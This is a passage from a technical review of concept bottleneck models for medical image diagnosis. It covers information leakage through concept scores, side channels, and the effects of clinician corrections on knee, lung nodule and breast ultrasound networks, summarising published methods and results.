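The last cause is a problem for developers who choose a linear predictor for its readable weights. If the effect of one finding depends on another, joint training can encode that dependence in the concept scores, where nobody can read it.

As an example of a missing concept, Parisini and colleagues describe a network that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy images. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the network's concepts. If the images contain some hint of spread, the network may encode it in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the encoded information about spread.

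*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two simpler tests. The first shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the network. The shuffled labels contain no information about the image or the diagnosis, so if the network still predicts the diagnosis well, its concept scores must carry other information. The second compares the network's accuracy using its own concept predictions with its accuracy using the true ones. A label-free CBM leaked strongly in these tests because its diagnosis predictor uses class information in the exact values of the scores.

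A leakage score measures the information available in the concept scores, not how the diagnosis predictor uses it. Independent and sequential CBMs can have the same concept predictor and therefore the same leakage score. But only the sequential CBM's diagnosis predictor was trained on the concept scores, so only it could have learned that 0.6 and 0.9 mean different things.

### Remedies and their costs

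Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only reliable option. It trains the diagnosis predictor on the true concept labels, which give every bone spur the same value, so the predictor cannot learn to use extra information hidden in the concept scores. In the knee experiment with all ten concepts, independent training raised the error only from 0.42 to 0.44.

Developers can also convert each score to a yes/no value, called a hard concept, so that 0.6 and 0.9 both become "yes". Parisini and colleagues regard a network with independent training and hard concepts as free of leakage by definition, and their leakage scores for such networks were close to zero. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts could capture a lot of information about the images. Hard concepts can also leak through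 their errors. If a concept predictor wrongly predicts spurs mainly in knees with a narrow joint space, "spur present" contains some information about the joint space. But a yes/no value can hold at most one bit, so each hard concept can leak much less than a continuous score.

Independent training can greatly reduce accuracy when concepts are missing. Espinosa Zarlenga trained networks to recognise 200 species of bird from 22 concepts instead of the usual 112. An independent CBM was right 47.6% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a network that also had access to unnamed image features.

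#### Using a decision tree to find the leak

Another approach is to allow some leakage but make it visible. In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) first train a decision tree on the true yes/no concepts. For the 200 knees, this tree would have two end points, one for knees without spurs and one for knees with them. They then try to split each end point further, using the scores for the concepts that led to it. They keep the minimum number of cases at each end point the same, so any new split must come from the extra information in the scores.

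At the end point for knees with spurs, a split at 0.75 would separate the 50 mild knees from the 50 severe ones. It would remove 1 bit of uncertainty for half of the knees, or 0.5 bits on average, which matches the result from the method of Makonnen and colleagues. The knees without spurs would have no useful split. The tree therefore shows which patients the leakage affects and which concept it comes through, and a developer can decide whether to keep the new split.

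This makes the explanation more transparent but not necessarily more useful. A rule such as "spur present, with a score above 0.75" does not show whether the score reflects the spur's size, the joint space or the type of X-ray machine. Ragkousis and Parbhoo calibrate the scores so they can serve as measures of confidence, but confidence that a spur exists is not a clinical reason to call arthritis severe. The method also works best with few concepts, because a large tree with many extra splits is hard to read.

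#### Penalising leakage during training

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a leakage penalty to the joint loss:

((I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y))²

The penalty is the task leakage score of Parisini and colleagues, squared instead of cut off at zero. Training requires a differentiable formula, so the program estimates the mutual information from smooth curves fitted to the distribution of the scores. The penalty gradually strengthens during training so that the network can learn the concepts first. The design also uses an additive diagnosis predictor, with a curve for each concept, to reduce the leakage that an overly simple predictor can cause.

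On news articles with photographs, the penalty reduced task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 98.0%. It also reduced inter-concept leakage, which it does not target. The results for 15 species of bird show a larger trade-off. These are for two sizes of image-and-text model:

| Network | Accuracy, smaller model | Task leakage | Accuracy, larger model | Task leakage |
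|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 91.3% | – | 95.8% | – |
| CBM with penalty | 79.3% | 0.026 | 85.3% | 0.045 |
| Independent CBM | 66.2% | 0.032 | 72.3% | 0.025 |

The CBM trained with the penalty was much more accurate than the independent CBM, but still more than 10 percentage points less accurate than the standard network. With the larger model, the penalty-trained CBM also leaked more than the independent one. The concept labels came from an image-and-text model instead of people, and none of the tests used medical images.

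The penalty has the same limitation as the measure it comes from. It pushes a spur score to contain the right amount of information about severity, even if some of that information is about something other than the spur. The concept loss has to prevent this, but it does so imperfectly when λ is low.

#### Testing on data with a known rule

On real scans, nobody knows the exact rule that links the findings to the diagnosis, so it is hard to distinguish leakage from the effects of missing concepts or bad labels. *Measuring What Matters*, by Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), therefore uses drawings of robots. A known rule assigns each robot to one of two types based on features such as the shape of its head and feet.

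In one test that would be easy to apply to a medical network, the researchers rounded each concept score to 0 or 1 and gave it back to the network. Rounding leaves the network's yes/no answers unchanged, so accuracy should not change much if the network uses only those answers. In networks with automatically chosen or labelled concepts, accuracy fell by about as much as when the researchers supplied the true concept values. For example, supplying the true values reduced the accuracy of a label-free CBM, which used labels from an image-and-text model, from 71.9% to 53.6%. It raised the accuracy of a standard CBM, which had accurate labels for the right concepts, from 84.5% to 92.0%.

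The rounding test needs no concept labels, so a hospital could run it on its own scans. But a small drop in performance would not prove leakage, because rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty.

### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Most real sets of concepts are incomplete, meaning the input contains information about the target that the concepts do not (I(y; x | c) > 0), because labels are expensive and nobody can list every useful concept in advance. A network that passes on only the concepts is then less accurate, and he thinks people will not accept a large loss of accuracy for a clearer explanation.

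He calls leakage benign if each concept's internal representation has two separable parts, one for the concept and one for some of the remaining information about the diagnosis. Correcting the concept changes only the first part. A single score such as 0.6 does not meet this definition because it has no second part, so replacing it with 1 also erases anything else it encoded.

To encourage benign leakage, he adds another training loss. The program replaces all the predicted concepts with their true values and penalises any error in the resulting diagnosis. The network therefore has to learn to use corrected concepts well and to keep other useful information where corrections do not destroy it.

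The main example is the bird network with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed features. Its concept predictions were about as good as those of the independent CBM, with a mean AUROC of 0.937 against 0.939. When several concepts were corrected, it was more accurate than the independent CBM with all of them corrected. Without the extra loss, some leaky networks hardly responded to corrections, which Espinosa Zarlenga accepts as evidence that leakage can be harmful.

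He also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two networks. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, close to the 4.5 shared by two independent CBMs with different random starts. Without the extra loss, only 2.0 were the same. He concludes that the leaky network uses the concepts in much the same way as one that most researchers would call interpretable.

There is good evidence that leakage need not prevent useful corrections, but weaker evidence on whether the concepts explain the prediction. Comparing the largest weights cannot show how much the unnamed features contribute, because 500 small weights together can matter more than five large ones. The difference in accuracy suggests that these features contribute a lot, since the leaky network was right on about a quarter more of the photographs. The 500 features are also a side channel, which *Towards Reasonable Concept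 Bottleneck Models* excludes from its definition of leakage. A developer can disclose a side channel to users more easily than information hidden inside a score called "spiculation".

Leaked information may also fail to carry over to new kinds of cases. In one experiment by Skirzyński and colleagues, the concepts did not cover the feet of 40% of the test robots, because those types of foot were absent from the training set. A separate classifier could recover the missing foot shape from the vectors of a concept embedding model with 99% accuracy when trained on the new types of foot, but with only 30% to 90% accuracy when trained on the familiar ones. The vectors therefore contained the shape, but in a form that a predictor trained on the familiar types could not reliably use. A medical network could have the same difficulty with a rare kind of tumour.

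Parisini and colleagues, by contrast, consider a task unsuitable for a concept-based network if the available concepts cannot predict the diagnosis accurately enough and no further concept labels are available. They advise developers to test this first by predicting the diagnosis from the true concepts with increasingly flexible models. Espinosa Zarlenga would still build the network, because he considers a partial explanation better than none. He adds that when concepts are missing, a network without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either.

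That last argument leaves out a difference that matters to a clinician who reads the list of findings as the full reason for the diagnosis. Without leakage, the list may describe the disease incompletely, but it includes everything the diagnosis predictor used. Suppose a nodule network has no concept for converging blood vessels, and a radiologist sees them on the scan. If nothing leaks, the predicted probability of cancer doesn't account for the vessels, and the radiologist can reasonably raise it. If information about the vessels has leaked into the spiculation score, the probability already accounts for them and raising it would count the same evidence twice, but the list of findings looks the same in both cases.

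How much leakage matters depends on the task. For the knees, the ten true concepts leave an error of only 0.16, so there is little reason to accept leakage, and developers would gain more by predicting the concepts better. For appendicitis, where the listed concepts omit the width of the appendix, a doctor might reasonably prefer the more accurate network with extra information. The doctor should then treat its findings as observations to check and assume that the diagnosis also depends on things not on the list.

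## Whether the diagnosis depends on the predicted concepts

Measuring the accuracy of the concept scores, or the leakage in them, doesn't show how the diagnosis would change if those scores changed. Shen and colleagues' nodule network correctly classified one nodule as benign while getting four of its five findings wrong, and WeakSup diagnosed most nodules correctly even though its concept predictions were no better than guessing. Developers have to alter the concepts and recompute the diagnosis to find out whether it depends on them.

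### Four tests of dependence

| Test | What the developer does | What a large effect shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Replaces predicted concepts with a reader's labels | The diagnosis uses the concepts | Has no effect if the predictions were already right |
| Shuffling | Gives each patient another patient's concept scores | The network's accuracy depends on those scores | Correlated concepts can make up for the shuffled one |
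| Sweep | Moves one concept from low to high and holds the rest fixed | The diagnosis responds to that score | Can create combinations that no patient has |
| Refitting | Trains a new diagnosis predictor without the concepts | The concepts add information that the other inputs lack | Describes the new predictor, not the old one |

Shuffling all the concepts together is uninformative in a strict CBM, because the diagnosis has no other input and accuracy must fall to chance. Shuffling is more useful when applied to single concepts, or to networks with a side channel that bypasses the concepts. Researchers also use it to check corrections. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test on photographs that raises the scores of the concepts known to be present, then repeats the edits with the concept labels scrambled. Both versions raise the same number of scores per image, so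 if the scrambled edits helped equally, the meaning of the concepts could not explain the improvement.

Small effects from changing a concept are hard to interpret. For a CBM that classifies polyps, *Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models with vision-language concept alignment* reports the effect of setting one concept at a time to zero. The F1 score, originally 93.79%, changed by between −0.80 and +0.40 percentage points. The paper concludes that the network combines many findings, as endoscopists do. Overlapping concepts would produce the same result, since the others could make up for the one set to zero. The paper calls these edits "functional probes rather than causal tests", because a zero may be unlike any value that occurred in training.

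Developers can also refit a network with meaningless concepts. Tapli and colleagues used random strings of letters as concept names and still classified everyday photographs into 100 classes with more than 85% accuracy. As with the random concepts of Schmalwasser and colleagues, the scores were weighted sums of the image features, so the classifier could recover those features whatever the concepts were called. Tapli and colleagues add a non-linear step before the concept scores and recommend comparing relevant with irrelevant concepts as standard practice.

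### A side channel in numbers

Suppose a network computes the probability of cancer from

log-odds = −2 + 0.3c + 3s

Here c is 1 if the network reports spiculation and 0 otherwise, and s is an image score, also 0 or 1, that is not one of the concepts. If s is 1, switching c from 0 to 1 raises the probability of malignancy from 0.73 to 0.79. If c is 1, switching s from 1 to 0 lowers it from 0.79 to 0.15. With a cut-off of 0.5, a radiologist can never change the diagnosis by correcting the spiculation. Yet if s is usually 1 for spiculated nodules, "spiculated" and "malignant" will appear together on the screen, and spiculation will look like the reason for the diagnosis.

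The side channel also makes corrections ambiguous. Koh and colleagues point out that the direct path from the image may also carry information about the concept. If s partly measures spicules, setting c to 0 removes only some of the network's evidence for them.

Debot and Marra measure this reliance with a Sidechannel Independence Score. They replace each patient's side channel with something that does not depend on the image, such as an average over the values in the training data, and count how often the diagnosis stays the same. In the example, if s is 1 for half of the patients and 0 for the rest, averaging over s gives a probability of malignancy of 0.43 without spiculation and 0.47 with it, so every nodule is classified as benign. That matches the original diagnosis for half of the patients, so the score is 0.5.

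The score can be misleading when disease is rare. If s is 1 for only 10% of patients, the averaged probabilities are 0.18 and 0.22, so the network again classifies every nodule as benign. The score is then 0.9, although s alone still determines each diagnosis. A hospital should therefore compare the score with the share of patients the network classifies as benign. The sample also needs to be large, since with 1,000 test images the formula Debot and Marra use gives a margin of about 4 percentage points, twice the margin in their own example.

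They also turn the measure into a training penalty on the difference between predictions with and without the side channel. This penalty made the networks they tested rely more on concepts and respond better to corrections. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a simpler method, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the side channel during training. Networks trained with more dropout relied more on concepts. With a dropout rate of only 0.1, the networks fell below the paper's threshold for interpretability once about 40% of the concepts were missing.

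A model can rely heavily on a side channel even when no concepts are missing. Suppose a disease is present when a patient has exactly one of two findings. A linear diagnosis predictor cannot express this rule, even with perfect concepts, so the model will learn it through the side channel. Debot and Marra conclude that a simpler predictor can make a network easier to interpret but more dependent on uninterpretable inputs.

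### Correcting findings on knee X-rays

Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing predicted knee findings with the dataset's labels. They ranked the ten concepts once, on validation images, and corrected them in that order for every knee. Correcting the first two concepts reduced the RMSE for severity from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

How much corrections helped depended on how the CBM was trained. The independent CBM was slightly less accurate than the others before corrections but the most accurate once all ten concepts were corrected, as expected for a diagnosis predictor trained on true concept labels. A joint CBM with a concept weight of only 0.01 became slightly less accurate after corrections, because its concept scores no longer matched the findings they were named after. CBMs with a linear diagnosis predictor benefited less than those with a small neural network,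 despite similar accuracy beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference.

The experiment shows that the predicted severity depends on the concept scores in most of these networks, and in broadly the right way. It is weaker evidence that a radiologist's corrections would help in a clinic. The concepts also define the KL grade, so their true values are bound to predict it well. And because of the automatic zeros in the stored labels, some corrections simply indicate that the knee is healthy. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist and a CBM might do better together than either would alone, but say that only careful human studies could establish this.

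### Choosing which finding to ask about

A radiologist has no time to check every concept on every image. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, developed a method, CooP, that picks the next concept to ask about for each patient. It gives every unchecked concept a score:

score = α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost

Uncertainty is the entropy of the concept prediction, which is highest at a probability of 0.5. Influence is the expected change in the probability of the current diagnosis once the concept's label is known, and cost reflects how hard the concept is to label. CooP selects the concept with the highest score, obtains its label, updates the diagnosis and repeats until the budget runs out. Chauhan and colleagues tune the three weights on a validation set.

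The influence formula averages the possible outcomes before comparing them with the current prediction, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a bone spur has a probability of 0.5, and severe arthritis has a probability of 0.8 with the spur, 0.2 without it and 0.5 at present. Finding out whether the spur is present will move the prediction by 0.3 either way, but the average outcome is still 0.5, so the influence is zero. Averaging the sizes of the changes would avoid this. The uncertainty term partly compensates, since it is highest for concepts with a probability of 0.5.

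CooP outperformed a fixed order of questions on knee X-rays, chest X-rays and bird images. The size of the gain is unclear, because the advantage after about five questions is 5 to 10% in the paper's abstract but 20 to 25% in its results. On the knee X-rays, a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) did slightly better than CooP after the first few questions.

The chest X-ray result provides little evidence about diagnosis. Chauhan and colleagues used 13 of the 14 CheXpert labels as concepts and the remaining one, "No Finding", as the target. The concepts nearly define that target, since a single confirmed abnormality such as a pneumothorax rules it out. All the labels also come from the same reports. CooP was therefore learning which questions most quickly establish whether an X-ray meets that definition, which is much easier than inferring a disease from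 its signs.

### Correcting breast ultrasound descriptors

A test against cancer records avoids this circularity. Bunnell, Glaser and colleagues (2024), in *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound*, used 8,854 images from 994 women in Hawai'i and the Pacific Islands, 249 of whom had cancer according to a tumour registry. A radiologist labelled the BI-RADS descriptors without knowing which women had cancer. The network finds each lesion, classifies its shape, orientation, margin, echo pattern and posterior features as suspicious or not, and computes the chance of cancer from these five scores. One version adds a side channel of a single number.

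Correcting a soft concept requires a decision about what number should represent the radiologist's "yes". Bunnell and colleagues tried two answers. A minimal correction moves a wrong score just past the cut-off, to a probability of 0.51 for the right answer, and a maximal one moves it to 0.99. These are the AUROCs for cancer:

| Diagnosis predictor | No correction | Minimal | Maximal |
|---|---|---|---|
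| Linear | 0.863 | 0.885 | 0.839 |
| Non-linear | 0.865 | 0.875 | 0.823 |
| Non-linear, with side channel | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.851 |

A network trained without the descriptors reached 0.850. The paper's abstract reports an improvement from 0.876 to 0.885, but the results give 0.863 as the linear CBM's starting point.

Minimal and maximal corrections supply the same correct answers, but minimal ones helped both versions without a side channel, while maximal ones made every version worse. Bunnell and colleagues think this is because the diagnosis predictor learned from the network's own soft scores and then had to handle unfamiliar values. Koh and colleagues faced the same choice when classifying birds and set each corrected logit to the 5th or 95th percentile of its training values. Developers should therefore test the conversion from a radiologist's answer to a score as carefully as they test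 the network.

The version with the side channel gained nothing from minimal corrections, which Bunnell and colleagues take as a sign that it ignores the descriptors. But maximal corrections lowered its AUROC by 0.024, so it cannot ignore them completely. More likely, it uses the descriptors but already gets much of their information about cancer through the side channel.

The corrections also depend on which radiologist makes them. A second radiologist labelled some of the images, and the kappa between the two radiologists was 0.73 for margin but only 0.31 for posterior features. The network was also weakest on posterior features, with an AUROC of 0.616, compared with at least 0.842 for the other descriptors. Many of its errors were therefore probably on posterior features, where another radiologist would most often have given a different correction.

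### Corrections that make the diagnosis worse

Correcting one concept can worsen a diagnosis if other errors remain. Suppose the 15 mm nodule from the equation of Deng and colleagues is benign, spiculated and calcified, but the network misses the spiculation and the calcification. The predicted chance of cancer is 27%. If a radiologist corrects only the spiculation, it rises to 63%. Correcting the calcification as well lowers it to 24%, close to the original prediction because the two errors had almost cancelled out.

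In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) use the term "partial intervention harm" for cases where correcting only some of the concepts increases the error, and they find more of it when concepts are missing. They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even in networks that very nearly meet the conditions Espinosa Zarlenga proposed for benign leakage. Training a network to perform well with every concept corrected does not reliably prevent this harm, because radiologists usually correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues therefore take a sequence of corrections and penalize each one that increases the error.

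However, less harm does not necessarily mean better corrections. If a network's diagnosis did not depend on its concepts, wrong or incomplete corrections would not worsen it, but good ones would not improve it either. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, therefore measure both harm and useful gain on the same corrections. Harm is the average increase in the diagnosis loss, counting helpful corrections as zero, and useful gain is the average decrease, counting harmful ones as zero.

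One study compared two ways of training concept embedding models on three collections of breast ultrasound images: minimising the average loss over possible corrections, and minimising the worst loss. Starting from the same uncorrected predictions, worst-case training reduced both the harm and the useful gain from corrections. For networks trained and tested on the largest collection, harm fell by 0.039 and gain by 0.073, so the loss after correction was 0.034 higher than with average-loss training. The loss was higher in all 21 combinations of training and test data, but these combinations share images and networks, so the results are not independent. In a separate set of 146 cases, the difference could have been due to chance. The networks also predicted concepts poorly, doing worse on every descriptor in that collection than a rule that always gives the most common answer.

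Lai and colleagues also tested Verghese and colleagues' penalty on birds. It reduced harm for all 80 sets of concepts they tried, but it also raised the predictions' loss for every set, mostly because the predictions were already worse before anyone corrected a concept.

### Stored labels and real readers

The corrections in all these medical experiments, and in those of Ma and Gilhuijs, whose largest improvement was on lung nodules, came from stored labels. Ma and Gilhuijs call their test an oracle analysis because it assumes that someone knows which predictions are wrong, and they leave tests with radiologists to future work. A radiologist would have to find the errors, would miss some, and would occasionally "correct" a prediction that was right. In the bird experiment of Bogani and colleagues, participants changed only a third of the wrong concepts.

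*Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning* comes closer to real use by having people help a chest X-ray network recognise tuberculosis whenever its two most likely answers were within 0.3 of each other in probability. A student's input improved the results more than a non-expert's, but expertise wasn't the only difference between them. The non-experts could only mark regions of the image, which had less effect than input about concepts. A study in which radiologists correct a network's findings during their own reading, with biopsy results as the reference standard, would show far more than another test with stored labels.

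### Eight nodule concepts against size alone

Refitting without the concepts gave an unfavorable result in a study of lung nodules. Tushar, Adamo and Rubin (August 2026), in *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks*, built CBMs on two large pretrained CT networks. CT-FM, which was trained on whole CT scans, describes a nodule with 512 numbers, while FMCIB, which was trained specifically on nodules, uses 4,096. Tushar and colleagues left both networks unchanged and trained linear models to predict the eight LIDC-IDRI characteristics from these numbers, using the readers' median ratings of 2,610 nodules.

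An additive diagnosis predictor then computes the chance of cancer from the eight concept scores and the nodule's size. It learned from 5,302 nodules in LUNA25, a collection from a US screening trial. Tushar and colleagues tested it on 581 other LUNA25 nodules and on 2,487 nodules from a screening programme at Duke University, where 264 were malignant. For comparison, they predicted cancer from size alone and from the pretrained networks' numbers without concepts or size:

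| Inputs to the diagnosis | AUROC, LUNA25 | AUROC, Duke |
|---|---|---|
| Size alone | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Size and eight concepts, CT-FM | 0.86 (0.80 to 0.92) | 0.72 (0.68 to 0.75) |
| Size and eight concepts, FMCIB | 0.86 (0.79 to 0.92) | 0.73 (0.70 to 0.76) |
| CT-FM numbers only | – | 0.60 |
| FMCIB numbers only | – | 0.67 |

Eight concepts did not measurably improve on a single diameter. Both CBMs did better at Duke than the networks' raw numbers, but this comparison favours the CBMs because only they received the size. Tushar and colleagues plan to test the raw numbers together with size. They conclude that most of the discrimination comes from size and that the concepts mainly make the prediction easier to interpret.

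Part of the reason is that the concept predictions were poor. These are the R² values on LIDC-IDRI nodules held out of training:

| Concept | CT-FM | FMCIB |
|---|---|---|
| Subtlety | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Spiculation | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Texture | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Lobulation | 0.05 | 0.15 |

R² was near zero for calcification, sphericity and internal structure with both networks. Even the R² of 0.17 for spiculation means the typical error was 91% of what it would be if the model gave every nodule the average rating. FMCIB had an R² of 0.98 on its own training nodules, which shows why concepts should not be judged on the data used to train them. Concept accuracy was not measured on the screening nodules, which have no reader ratings. The study therefore shows only that these estimates of spiculation added nothing once the size was known. Spiculation itself may still help, since it had a large weight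 alongside size in the equation of Deng and colleagues, where radiologists supplied the findings.

Tushar and colleagues also raised each concept from its 10th to its 90th percentile while keeping the other inputs fixed. The predicted risk rose by an average of 0.04 with CT-FM and 0.07 with FMCIB for lobulation, 0.02 and 0.05 for subtlety, and 0.03 with both networks for spiculation. Sphericity, margin and calcification had little effect. The increases are small in absolute terms, but only 9% of the LUNA25 nodules were malignant, so a rise of 0.07 could nearly double a typical nodule's predicted risk.

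The sweeps and the comparison with size are compatible, because the diagnosis responds to the lobulation score but this response does not help separate cancers from benign nodules. This may be because larger nodules also get higher lobulation scores, so the score mostly repeats the information in the diameter. A sweep alone would have made the concepts look more useful than they were. Because the additive predictor shows size as a separate contribution, a radiologist can at least see how little the other findings matter.

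### Sweeps on drawings with a known rule

On real scans, nobody knows how much a sweep should change the diagnosis. FunnyNodules, a collection of artificial nodules by Gallée and colleagues, avoids this problem because its malignancy grades follow a known rule. However, its sweeps change the image rather than a number inside the network. Skirzyński and colleagues also distinguish correcting a predicted concept from editing the input so that the concept really changes. Only correcting the predicted concept tests whether the diagnosis depends on the reported score.

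Gallée and colleagues drew 100 nodules for each setting of a feature. Raising spiculation from 1 to 5 should increase the malignancy grade by 1.4 on average, but HierViT's prediction rose by 1.63, so its diagnosis responds slightly too strongly to spiculation.

An average can also hide a large effect. For example, an oval outline might add 2 to the malignancy score or subtract 2, depending on whether the nodule has an internal structure. The average effect over equal numbers of nodules with and without one would be zero, although the outline changes every nodule's score. Developers should therefore plot sweeps separately for different kinds of patients, unless the diagnosis predictor is additive.

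Gallée and colleagues also propose a Trust Index:

TI = diagnostic accuracy − (mean concept accuracy / diagnostic accuracy)

They interpret a positive index as a good diagnosis with poorly learned concepts, and a negative index as good concepts with a poorly learned rule. The goal is a value near zero. A joint CBM trained on 500 drawings had an index of −1.22. Its diagnostic accuracy was 0.498, which implies a concept accuracy of about 0.86, so the model had learned most of the concepts but not how to combine them. With 1,800 drawings, its diagnostic accuracy rose to 0.952.

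The index compares only two accuracies, so it does not measure whether the diagnosis depends on the predicted concepts. A plain multi-task ResNet-50 scored an almost ideal 0.001, even though its diagnosis does not use its concept outputs. The formula is also inconsistent. A network with 80% accuracy on both the diagnosis and the concepts gets −0.2, which would suggest a problem with the rule even though the accuracies are equal.

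### Removing a concept and retraining

If a test shows that the diagnosis depends on the wrong concept, correcting the predicted concepts for individual patients won't fix the network. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) describes a method in which people remove unwanted concepts and the network is then retrained. In one of the paper's datasets, waterbirds usually appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land, so a network can learn the scenery instead of the bird. Six people marked concepts such as "beach" and "forest" for removal.

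Removal alone can backfire. These are the accuracies on the worst-performing combination of bird and background, for a post-hoc CBM and for PIP-Net, which uses image patches as concepts:

| Network | Post-hoc CBM | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 71.9% |
| Concepts removed | 13.9% | 74.4% |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 33.2% | 72.5% |
| Removed, then CBDebug | 51.9% | 79.4% |

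The post-hoc CBM had few concepts and had relied so heavily on the scenery that it had little else to use. Ordinary retraining on the same photographs restored the shortcut through other concepts, such as "water" and "bamboo".

CBDebug, Enouen and Galhotra's own method, changes the training data instead. It scores every training image for the removed concepts, then trains a classifier to distinguish the real pairings of scores and labels from randomly shuffled ones. If the classifier gives an image a probability η of being shuffled, the image gets the weight η / (1 − η). A waterbird on land looks like a shuffled pairing, so it might get η = 0.8 and a weight of 4, while a waterbird on water might get η = 0.2 and a weight of 0.25. CBDebug also blends examples of the unwanted concepts into low-weight images. For a chest X-ray network that relied on drains, the same weighting would give more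 weight to patients who had a pneumothorax but no drain.

The only medical test of CBDebug used skin lesions, and a language model chose the concepts to remove. The AUROC was 0.39 for the original network, 0.38 after ordinary retraining and 0.58 with CBDebug, with a standard deviation of 0.12 between runs. CBDebug clearly improved on a network that was worse than guessing, but the result was close to chance. The method also works only for shortcuts that appear as concepts, so it cannot remove the effect of scanner noise on a concept score such as "spiculation".

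### Changing a score and changing a disease

Even if correcting a predicted concept reliably improves the diagnosis, that does not prove that the concept causes the disease. Spicules, for example, are a result of the cancer, not its cause. Koh and colleagues stress that an intervention changes a value inside the network, not the patient. Changing "spiculated" to "smooth" may lower the predicted chance of cancer from 63% to 27%, but it does not change the nodule.

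Correcting the score can still help, because an effect of a disease is evidence for it, as is a sign that only shares a cause with the disease. Correlations between labels don't distinguish these cases either. *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* reports correlations with malignancy of 0.60 for lobulation and 0.59 for spiculation, and describes them only as associations.

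This is rarely a drawback for diagnosis, since radiologists also rely on signs that a disease produces. It matters if someone uses the network to predict the effect of a treatment. Surgically removing bone spurs would probably lower the severity that a knee CBM predicts, but it would not restore the worn cartilage.
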